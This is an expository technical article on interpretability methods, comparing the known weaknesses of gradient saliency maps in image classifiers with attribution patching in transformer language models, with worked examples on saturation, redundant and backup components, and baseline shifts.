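# What the critiques of gradient saliency maps in vision imply for attribution patching in language models

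## What do saliency maps and attribution patching compute?

Nobody can tell why a neural network produced a given output just by reading its millions or billions of learned weights. Attribution methods try to explain an output by scoring how much each part of the input, or each part of the network, contributed to it. The gradient saliency map, the first widely used attribution method for image classifiers, scores each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. Attribution patching, a newer method for language models, uses the same kind of derivative to score the model's internal parts. Researchers use it to find the few parts, among thousands or billions, that produce a behaviour.

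Gradient methods have a mixed record in vision. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the gradient through an inactive unit is zero even when the unit's inactivity carries information. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular saliency maps still looked much the same. Whether these criticisms apply to attribution patching depends on what each method computes.

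### Gradients of an image classifier

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and outputs one score for each class it knows. Write S(x) for the score of the class of interest, say "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on S. They began with a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ is the importance of pixel i. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that linear function are the partial derivatives of S. The saliency map is their magnitude:

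saliency of pixel i = absolute value of ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

One run of backpropagation, the procedure used in training to compute derivatives backwards from the output, gives the derivatives for every pixel at once. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest derivative magnitude among the colour channels at each pixel. The resulting maps contained information about where objects were. Using them with a network trained only on image labels, the researchers entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for localisation.

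A derivative measures sensitivity, though, which differs from contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the final capital is about ten times as sensitive to the second investment. But if the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second only 100. The paper calls the derivative a local attribution because it describes infinitesimal changes around the input, and calls a score global when it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

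Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value gives the simplest global score, gradient times input:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues interpret this product as a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Setting feature i to zero changes it by −xᵢ. If S were linear, with the gradient it has at x, this change would lower the score by xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ.

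Occlusion skips the estimate by setting the feature to zero and running the network again. Its score is S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0). This requires a new run for every pixel or patch of pixels, and Ancona and colleagues cite cases in which a single image took hours.

Zero is only one possible reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause are implicitly comparing it with the outcome in the cause's absence, so that an attribution method needs an explicit baseline input x′ to stand for absence. They suggest a black image for vision and an all-zero embedding for text. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

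score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method averages gradients because the gradient at a single point can be zero if the function is flat there (saturation). The feature scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

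### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer has a long vector called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a model that interpretability researchers often study). The vector starts as an embedding of the token. In each layer, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) read from the stream and add their outputs to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs.

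Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position from the residual stream. The dot products of one position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones are its attention scores. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values, with each position contributing in proportion to its weight, and writes a linear transformation of the result to the residual stream.

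An MLP works within one position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's components and passes it through a nonlinear activation function, typically a curve that is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. Before the stream enters an attention head or MLP, LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard deviation of one, so the influence of each contribution depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. After the last layer, a linear map converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

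A component is any internal part of the model that can receive a score: an attention head's query, key, value or output, a single neuron, a whole layer's output, or a feature that another method has learned from the activations. Its activation is the value it takes on a given prompt, usually a vector.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Activation patching measures what a component does by swapping its activation between two runs of the model. The standard example is indirect object identification. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", for which GPT-2 Small correctly predicts " Mary". The corrupted prompt changes only the giver, from John to Mary, which makes " John" the right continuation. The metric is the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John", so it is high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one.

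To test one component, say the output of one attention head at the last token, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite the head's output with the stored clean value and let everything after it recompute.
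4. Read the metric once more. The change from step 2 is the head's exact effect.

If that one replacement shifts the model's answer most of the way from " John" to " Mary", the head's output must have contained information about which name occurred twice. Nanda applied the procedure to the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the patch restored the clean answer only at the position of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token. At those layers, the model moves the information between the two positions without passing it through the tokens in between.

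The pair of prompts acts as a control because both are English sentences about a shop and both call for a name at the end. Components that detect English or promote names in general do roughly the same thing in both runs, so swapping their activations changes little. The logit difference also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally. It equals the difference between the two log probabilities, since the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total.

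Patching can also go the other way, with corrupted activations put into the run on the clean prompt. In either direction, the patched run receives the replacement activations and the source run supplies them. In the steps above, the patched run uses the corrupted prompt and the source run uses the clean one. Researchers often call this direction denoising and the reverse noising. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use noising in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of attribution patching at scale, and regard denoising as equally valid. The two directions can identify different components as important. In Nanda's example, a behaviour needs head A or head B but not both. Patching clean A into the corrupted run restores the behaviour because A is sufficient, but patching corrupted A into the clean run changes nothing because A is not necessary while B is intact.

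### Attribution patching as a tangent to activation patching

Activation patching needs one forward pass for every component it tests, and models have many components. Attribution patching avoids these separate passes by using gradients to estimate the effects that activation patching measures exactly.

Fix the model's weights, the patched run's prompt and one component. Let a be the component's activation on the patched run, and let δ be the activation difference, the source run's activation minus a. The source run's activation is therefore a + δ. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of this one activation, with everything downstream recomputing as it changes. In these terms activation patching measures

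exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

The Taylor expansion of M around a is

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the exact effect on the left. Keeping only the first term on the right gives the attribution patching score:

attribution patching = ∇M(a)·δ

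*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same notation and defines the error as the exact effect minus this estimate. The leading term of the error is the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ, so the estimate is exact when the rest of the network responds linearly to the patch and becomes less accurate as the response becomes more curved.

As a made-up example, suppose a head outputs (0.2, 1.0) on the patched run and (1.2, 0.5) on the source run, and the gradient of the metric at the head's output is (2, −1). Then δ = (1.0, −0.5), and the score is 2 × 1.0 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5. Attribution patching predicts that the swap would raise the logit difference by 2.5, which only an actual patch can confirm.

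Backpropagation reduces the computation needed. A forward pass on the source run gives the source activation of every component, a forward pass on the patched run gives every a, and one backward pass from the metric gives every gradient. Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients with respect to weights, but here the weights stay fixed and we compute gradients with respect to activations. After these three passes, we can compute the score of any component in the model with a multiplication and a sum.

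Nanda calculates the difference in compute for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a speed-up of roughly 30,000 times. The gap is far wider for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Nanda concedes that the GPT-2 XL comparison overstates the advantage of attribution patching, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only those that matter. Even so, fine-grained sweeps of large models are impractical without some approximation, and both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to shortlist components and activation patching to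 check them.

Linearity also makes scores additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Exact effects need not add up this way. Because an earlier component's output is one term in the sum that a later component reads, attribution patching can also score the connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching, which scores every such connection, or edge, and keeps the highest-scoring ones as a candidate circuit, meaning a subnetwork that may carry out the task.

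Attribution patching takes the gradient on the run that receives the patch, because the patch changes that run's activations. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted prompt and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Kramár and colleagues, and Syed and colleagues, patch in the other direction and take the gradient on the clean prompt. The direction affects the estimate. For example, if M(a) = a² and the activations on the two runs are 1 and 1.5, the exact effect of going from 1 to 1.5 is 1.25, but the estimate understates it as 2 × 0.5 = 1. Going back, the exact effect is −1.25, and the estimate overstates its size as 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. In a real model, even the exact effects in the two directions may not be equal and opposite, because the rest of the network is processing a different prompt in each case.

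### Where the formulas meet

Side by side, the language-model methods look like two of the vision methods with the symbols changed.

| Method | Score | Reference value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | absolute value of ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ | none | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ | zero | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂S/∂xᵢ between x′ and x | chosen baseline x′ | 20 to 300 calls to the network |
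| Occlusion | S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) | zero | 1 forward pass per feature |
| Attribution patching | ∇M(a)·δ | activation on the source run | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| Activation patching | M(a + δ) − M(a) | activation on the source run | 1 forward pass per component |

Gradient times input uses a baseline of zero. With a general baseline, the formula becomes gradient times (input minus baseline). If the "input" is the internal activation a and the baseline is the source run's activation, a + δ, then input minus baseline is −δ. The product is −∇M(a)·δ, which is the attribution patching score with its sign reversed. The signs differ by convention, because vision methods compute what a feature adds over the baseline, while attribution patching estimates the effect of moving the component to the baseline. A ranking by absolute value is the same either way. If the source activation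 is zero, then δ = −a and, apart from the sign, the score is exactly gradient times input, computed at an internal activation.

Activation patching corresponds to occlusion in the same way, and the correspondence locates the error of the gradient estimate. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion equals the feature's value times its average gradient as that one feature moves between zero and its actual value. The same step of calculus gives, for a patch,

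M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · (average of ∇M between a and a + δ)

Attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point instead of that average. In the a² example, the average slope between 1 and 1.5 is 2.5, and 2.5 × 0.5 gives exactly 1.25. Integrated gradients also averages along a path, but it changes all the input features together, so its score for one feature generally differs from the result of occluding that feature.

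Recording internal activations on a second, reference input also has a precedent in vision. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016, compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, and they too write the difference as δ. At each nonlinearity, however, DeepLIFT replaces the ordinary gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input.

Although the two methods share this algebra, attribution patching differs from a saliency map in ways that bear on the old criticisms. It scores internal components, such as heads and neurons, instead of pixels. People tend to judge a map of pixel scores by whether it looks like the object, which they can't do with a list of components. Components also affect one another, unlike pixels. Replacing the output of a head in layer 3 changes the input to every head in later layers, and the gradient has to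 account for all of those routes to the output.

Attribution patching takes its reference from a second run that differs from the patched run in one chosen detail. A reference of zero would instead represent the absence of everything a component does. Nanda also tried a version without a corrupted prompt, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient to approximate the effect of setting that weight to zero. This version quickly identified many of the important heads in the indirect-object task, but it also seemed to pick up connections that only help the model work out that a name should come next. Comparing paired prompts would have cancelled these out.

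Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of confounded errors of the attribution method with errors of the model and with artefacts of unnatural, perturbed images. Attribution patching can be tested directly, because it is by definition an estimate of the effect of one specified intervention, and anyone with the compute can carry out that intervention and compare the numbers. The comparison shows whether the gradient predicts the effect of the patch, but not whether the patch was a good experiment, since a corrupted run with one clean activation in it is also a state that the model would never reach by itself.

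## Does a contrasting prompt cure gradient saturation?

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as a flattening of the output around the input. Where the output is flat, a gradient method gives a score of zero even to features that pushed the output to that level.

Attribution patching can still suffer from gradient saturation, though comparing two prompts may make it less vulnerable than a saliency map. The second prompt determines how far each activation moves, but the gradient is still computed at a single point, where the output may barely respond to small changes in the activation.

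### Flat regions in vision models

Shrikumar and colleagues raised the problem in 2016 with a network small enough to check by hand. It outputs 0.5 on the reference input, where both inputs are zero, and 0.1 when both are −1. Moving the inputs to −1 lowers the output by 0.4, yet both gradients there are zero. This happens because the network contains a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. The unit's activation is 2 on the reference input but zero when both inputs are −1, and small changes to the inputs leave it at zero. Sigmoid and tanh units, common as gates in recurrent networks, have a similar problem because their gradients are close to zero at both high and low inputs.

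The same paper includes a test on a network trained to detect when the DNA patterns GATA and CAGATG occur together. On the sequence shown in the paper, DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. The test does not establish that saturation caused the miss.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the objection into a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients fail this requirement on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, x accounts for the whole change in f, but the slope at 2 is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, still lists sensitivity among the axioms it uses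 to compare methods.

A version with two inputs comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the later paper on DeepLIFT. For inputs that are not negative, their network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is past the point where f levels off, so both gradients are zero. Occluding either input alone also has no effect, because setting it to zero leaves a sum of 1 and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are zero. DeepLIFT, with (0, 0) as the reference input, gives each input a score of 0.5.

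### A wrong slope and a redundant input

This example combines two separate problems. First, a gradient can misrepresent the effect of a finite change, as it does for 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where occlusion would give the right answer. Second, x₁ and x₂ are redundant. Either is enough by itself, so even an exact measurement of the effect of removing one gives zero.

If the slope is wrong, attribution patching misses an effect that activation patching would have found. But when a component is redundant, the exact effect is itself zero, which is uninformative. A score of zero is then correct, so more or better gradients cannot improve the estimate.

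Real components can have both problems at once. At (1, 0.5), setting x₁ to zero lowers f from 1 to 0.5, so x₁ is only partly redundant. Its gradient is still zero because the sum of 1.5 is past the bend. Activation patching would measure half of x₁'s contribution, while attribution patching would measure none of it.

### The contrast supplies the distance but not the slope

If the gradient is zero, the score ∇M(a)·δ is zero however large δ is. Suppose x in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an internal activation, with a value of 2 on the patched run and 0 on the source run. Then δ is −2, the slope is 0 and the score is 0, but the exact effect is −1. The same arithmetic would apply to an image with a well-chosen baseline, so attribution patching fails Sensitivity(a) too.

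Swapping the roles of the two runs changes the result. Starting from 0, the slope is 1 and δ is 2, so the score is 2, twice the exact effect of 1. A researcher who checks the highest scores with activation patching will find this component and correct the number, but will never check a component that scores zero. Both Nanda and Kramár et al. regard overestimates as the less serious error for this reason.

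In a transformer, the attention softmax is an obvious place to look for flat regions. Take one query and vary its attention score s on one token, with the scores on all other tokens fixed. If R is the sum of the other exponentiated scores, the attention weight on the token is

w = eˢ / (eˢ + R) = σ(s − ln R)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Its slope is w(1 − w), which peaks at 0.25 when the weight is one half and shrinks towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. The table gives a few patches of this one score, measured relative to ln R.

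| Score on patched run | Score on source run | Exact change in weight | Change predicted by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| −6 | 6 | 0.995 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.357 |

When the score goes from 6 to −2, the head stops attending to a token that had almost all of its attention, and the slope predicts about a forty-fifth of the change. The reverse patch starts at −2, where the curve is steeper, and the prediction is only 4% too low. Between 6 and −6, the estimate fails in both directions because the curve is flat at both ends. Starting at 0, the estimate is twice the actual change and would put the weight at an impossible 1.5. In the last row, the weight goes from about 0.3 to 0.7. Nanda gives this as an example of a change that attribution patching should handle well,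 but expected trouble with circuits that depend on a few attention weights starting very close to zero or one.

Reversing the patch therefore helps when a component is saturated on only one prompt and the gradient is taken on the other. It does not help when the component is saturated at opposite ends on the two prompts, which a sharp contrast may well cause. If a head attends almost entirely to Mary on the clean prompt and almost entirely to John on the corrupted one, its weight on Mary falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but the gradient at either end is too small to reveal the effect. If the weight is saturated at the same end on both prompts, it hardly changes, so there is little effect to miss.

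Scoring both directions takes only one more backward pass than scoring one, because both use the same two forward passes. But the reversed patch is a different experiment, and denoising is not always the easier direction to estimate. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, did notably worse on the indirect-object task when they evaluated it by denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

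### False negatives among queries and keys

How much saturation matters in practice depends on how often important components start on a flat part of the softmax. Kramár and colleagues looked for such cases in the open-weights language model Pythia-12B. The clean prompt asked which country Barcelona is in, and the source prompt named Beijing instead. The researchers treated every attention head's query, key, value and output at every token position as a separate component. They measured each component's exact effect by patching and compared the resulting ranking with the one from attribution patching.

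Many components with large effects ranked far too low, and queries and keys stood out among these false negatives. The researchers recorded how much patching each query and key changed attention probability at most. Many of the false negatives caused large changes, as one would expect if the softmax had moved a long way from a flat starting point.

This link is weak evidence by itself. A query or key affects the output only by changing attention, so any query or key with a large effect should come with a noticeable change in attention, whether or not the softmax was saturated. Correcting only the softmax step and checking whether the false negatives go away provides better evidence.

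### The query-key fix

Recomputing one softmax is cheap compared with rerunning the rest of the model. The fix by Kramár and colleagues does this step exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the query.
2. Run it on the other prompt, the one that would receive the patch. Store the head's keys and the attention weights w at the query's position, and use the backward pass to get ∂M/∂w, the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights.
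3. Combine the source query with the stored keys and apply the softmax. This gives w′, the attention weights that the head would have after a real patch of the query.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the products.

As a formula:

corrected score of a query = (w′ − w) · ∂M/∂w

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. On the patched run, the first token's attention score is 6 above the second's, and the source query would put it 2 below. Let the metric's gradients with respect to the two attention weights be 2 and −1. The ordinary method approximates the changes in the weights as −0.020 and 0.020, which gives an estimated effect of −0.06. The true changes are −0.878 and 0.878, so the corrected estimate is −2.63. This is the exact effect if the metric is linear in the attention weights.

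Keys need one more step, because the queries at a key's own position and at all later positions read it. Replacing the key at position t changes one attention score for each of those queries, so the correction adds up their contributions:

corrected score of key t = Σ over queries q of (w′_q − w_q) · ∂M/∂w_q

Done naively, this takes on the order of T³ operations per head on a prompt of T tokens, since there are T keys and each requires new softmaxes for up to T queries. Kramár and colleagues reduce it to the order of T². When only the score for token t changes, the weights on the other tokens keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight on t, given by the sigmoid formula, determines the rest. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two forward passes. Nanda estimates that plain attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, so the corrected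 method stays under six.

In the Pythia-12B experiment, the corrected scores gave low ranks to far fewer of the queries and keys with large effects. Kramár and colleagues show the gain in plots of true against estimated rank and describe it as a major reduction in the false negative rate. Most of the improvement on attention components came from this query-key fix. GradDrop, their remedy for effects that cancel along different routes, contributed less. Because the fix replaces only the linear estimate of the softmax, the improvement makes saturated attention a much more convincing explanation for the low ranks than the colour-coded ranks alone did. For attention components scored over many prompt pairs, they recommend attribution patching with the query-key fix and without GradDrop.

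However, the fix applies only when the patched components are queries or keys. An early head may instead act by changing a later head's query. Its score still depends on a gradient backpropagated through the later head's softmax, and if that softmax is saturated, the early head's score can be near zero. Averaging gradients along the path from a to a + δ, as integrated gradients does, or adding a correction for curvature would address the problem more generally, but would take more compute.

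### Neurons and the final softmax

MLP neurons are flat only on the negative side. The GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged. If a patch raises a neuron's input from −4 to 2, the output rises by 1.95, but the slope at −4 predicts a change of −0.003, which also has the wrong sign. If a patch lowers the input from 2 to −4, the slope at 2 predicts a fall of 6.5, more than three times the actual fall.

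So a GELU neuron cannot fail in both directions the way a sharp attention weight can. If its input is far below zero on both prompts, the neuron is inactive on both and there is no effect to miss. If it is firmly on for one of them, a patch that starts from that run has a usable gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues described this case in 2016, an inactive unit whose inactivity is informative, and here taking the gradient on the other prompt cures the problem, apart from the overestimate.

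The estimate's accuracy also depends on whether a neuron is scored by its input or its output. Kramár and colleagues use the output. Patching either one has the same true effect, but the gradient at the output doesn't pass through the neuron's own GELU, so the estimate is more nearly linear. The gradient for earlier components still does, and it is near zero on the GELU's flat tail, so the estimate can miss a component that acts by switching the neuron on. For edge attribution patching, which scores connections, they propose a correction like the one for queries and keys. They estimate the change in the neuron's input linearly, recompute its output exactly, and multiply the change in output by the gradient. This adds almost no computation if every neuron is a separate component, but much more if a whole MLP layer counts as one.

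Saturation can also occur at the output. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the correct one leads by 7 logits. Its probability is 0.999, and its log probability is close to its maximum of zero. A patch that turns the lead into a deficit of 1 lowers the log probability by 1.31, but the slope predicts a fall of only 0.007. The difference between the two logits changes by −8, and this measure doesn't saturate at the output because it is linear in the logits. In the 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues similarly advised scoring contributions to a classifier's value before the final sigmoid or softmax. In their example, an input of 100 gets a score of 0.5 when it is the only one feeding a sigmoid, and 0.25 when a second input of 100 joins it. Measured before the sigmoid, it gets 100 both times.

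With log probability as the metric, the direction of patching matters again. Noising starts from the clean run, which is on the flat part of the curve when the model is confident. On the corrupted run, the originally correct token is often unlikely, and its log probability is then almost linear in the logits. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless used noising and negative log probability for their main results. They note that the logit difference might have favoured attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits.

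### Redundant components and the direction of the patch

Better slopes do nothing for redundancy, because the exact effect of a single patch is then already small. Nanda's example of a behaviour that needs either of two heads is an OR gate, and an AND gate behaves the opposite way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a component C that feeds the output and depends on two earlier components, A and B. Suppose all three are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. Patching A alone has these exact effects:

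| Circuit | Noising: corrupted A in the clean run | Denoising: clean A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | removes the output | no effect |
| C = A OR B | no effect | restores the output |

The same holds for B. Noising is therefore the better choice for an AND circuit and denoising for an OR circuit.

Attribution patching gives the same results, zeros included. If 1 means active and 0 means inactive, AND is AB and OR is A + B − AB. The slope with respect to A is B for AND and 1 − B for OR. These slopes are 1 and 0 on the clean run, where B is 1, and 0 and 1 on the corrupted run, where B is 0. Both formulas are linear in A when B is fixed, so the gradient estimate is exact in all four cases. The DeepLIFT example min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) is the OR circuit under noising. The gradient at (0, 0) gives each input a score of 1, which is also the exact effect of switching on that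 input alone, although switching on both raises the output by only 1.

Patching in both directions handles a pure AND and a pure OR, but not every combination of the two. In (A AND B) OR D, corrupting A under noising changes nothing because D is still active, and restoring A under denoising changes nothing because B is still inactive. The same holds for B, so single patches miss both components in either direction. Restoring A and B together brings back the output, so activation patching can find the pair if someone tests it. Attribution patching cannot, because its estimate for the pair is the sum of two zeros. Nanda notes more generally that patching several components at once is useful because it shows how they interact, which a linear approximation leaves out.

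The choice of prompts can sometimes remove an AND before any patching starts. In Nanda's account of the indirect-object task, heads that copy the answer, called name movers, combine a query about which name occurs twice with keys about each name's position. The query and keys are both necessary. But John and Mary appear in the same positions in the first clause of both prompts, so the keys already carry the right information on the corrupted run, and patching the query alone is enough. A zero baseline would not supply that information in the keys.

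If two components share responsibility for an effect, dividing the credit between them requires a convention. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole effect to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective. A single patch avoids this choice because it measures only the effect of one replacement in one context, but redundant components can then all score zero.

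### Backup heads

Networks can also contain components that take over only when another one fails. Nanda calls this serial redundancy, as opposed to parallel redundancy, in which several components do the same job at the same time. The best-known case is again in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small. Zeroing the output of head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, considerably changes the direct effect of some later heads on the logits. One of these is a backup name mover that does little while the original head is working.

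Nanda suggests that the backup heads are likely explained by attention dropout, which sets each attention weight to zero with a probability of, say, 10% during training and so makes it risky to rely on a single head. If so, models trained without dropout should have fewer backups. Nanda reports anecdotal evidence that such models have less redundancy but still have some, for reasons that are unclear.

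Under noising, a backup head can hide the importance of the name mover it replaces. When the patch replaces the name mover's output with a corrupted one, the backup compensates and the metric barely moves. This happens only if the later heads respond to the patched output as they would to damage, so an output from a similar prompt might not trigger the backup where zeros would. Denoising can produce a misleading positive. If a patch merely disrupts a head on the corrupted run, a backup may take over and happen to produce the clean answer, making it appear that the disrupted head carried the relevant information.

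When a head has a backup, the gradient estimate can be more informative than the exact effect of patching. In a toy model, let a head contribute a to the metric and its backup contribute ReLU(0.8 − a), so that the backup activates only when a drops below 0.8. Patching a from 1 to 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0.8, an exact effect of −0.2. Attribution patching gives −1, because the backup is inactive at a = 1 and doesn't affect the slope there. This overestimates the size of the effect by a factor of five, but it correctly identifies the head that normally contributes to the metric. Nanda saw something similar among the backup heads in GPT-2 Small and called the linear approximation "a feature not a bug" in this respect, while warning that the score may have the wrong sign. The benefit disappears if the backup responds to small changes in a. If a is 0.5 on the run being patched, for example,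 the backup is already compensating, so the two slopes cancel and the score is zero.

Comparisons with activation patching cannot detect this kind of omission. Kramár and colleagues counted false negatives against the exact effects measured by activation patching. They acknowledge that later components may compensate for a patched one, producing further false negatives that their measurements leave out.

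## Does multiplying by an activation difference avoid the faults of multiplying by the input?

Gradient times input and attribution patching both multiply a gradient by another factor, and either factor can make the product large. In vision, much of what people saw in the gradient-times-input maps came from the input. Attribution patching multiplies by the activation difference δ instead, which avoids some of the faults researchers found in gradient times input. But components whose activations differ a lot between the two prompts still tend to score high whatever the gradient is, and the linear estimate tends to be worst for those components.

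### The image inside the map

To find out how much of the product comes from the input, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed ImageNet image by two different sets of random numbers instead of a network's gradient. The two products were similar even when the random numbers differed drastically. The researchers concluded that methods that multiply the gradient by the input could mostly return the input when the gradient looks like noise, as image gradients tend to.

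If the random numbers are as often negative as positive, the signs of the two products are unrelated, but their magnitudes share the factor |xᵢ|. A pixel with a value of 0.9 will usually get a larger score than one with a value of 0.1, so a plot of the magnitudes looks like the image. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect especially strong on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits on a black background. If black is encoded as zero, every product outside the digit is exactly zero, and the digit's outline appears whatever the gradient is. A recognisable object in the map is therefore no evidence that a trained network's gradients are more than noise, although the random-number experiment does not show that they are noise.

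One fault of gradient times input is that it gives a pixel with a value of zero a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on that pixel. For example, to tell a 3 from an 8, a classifier has to detect that the strokes on the left are missing. In a picture of a 3 those pixels are black, with a value of zero, so they get no score. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) object in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that the multiplication restricts attribution to nonzero inputs without justification.

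### A shift that changes the map but not the model

Kindermans and colleagues also built pairs of networks that compute the same thing from differently encoded images. A neuron in the first layer of a network computes w·x + b before its nonlinearity. Add a constant vector m to every image and change the neuron's bias to b − w·m, and the neuron computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The two networks have the same later activations, outputs and gradients, so any difference between their maps comes from the attribution method. The experiment used a small MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.3%, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. The plain gradient maps were identical. The gradient times input maps differed, because shifting pixel i by mᵢ changes its score by mᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. With m = −1, the black background has a value of −1 and can receive a nonzero score,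 while the brightest ink has a value of 0 and cannot.

A suitable shift can put any picture into the saliency map. To give a pixel the score ŝ, one solves xᵢ + mᵢ = ŝ / (∂S/∂xᵢ) for the shift mᵢ. Kindermans and colleagues took ŝ from a hand-drawn cat and limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The gradient-times-input map, which is meant to explain how the network classified the digit, then visibly showed a cat. They point out that a person would notice the cat, but that it is unclear how anyone would notice a similar distortion in a language model, where there is no picture to inspect.

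Integrated gradients multiplies by the input minus a baseline, and whether it passed depended on the baseline. For the uniform shift of −1, a zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks. A black image gave identical maps, because the researchers defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which the shift also moved from 0 to −1. The black image failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, because the baseline has to shift by exactly the same vector as the input, and a uniform image shifts by the same amount at every pixel.

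### What the difference cancels

In attribution patching, the same network processes both prompts, so a constant shift in an activation affects the baseline as well as the input. Suppose a component's activation is shifted by any constant vector m on every prompt, and the biases of the layers that take it as input compensate. The activation is then a + m on the patched run and a + δ + m on the source run. The difference is still δ and the gradient is unchanged, so the score ∇M(a)·δ stays the same. Multiplying the gradient by the activation itself would have changed the score by ∇M(a)·m.

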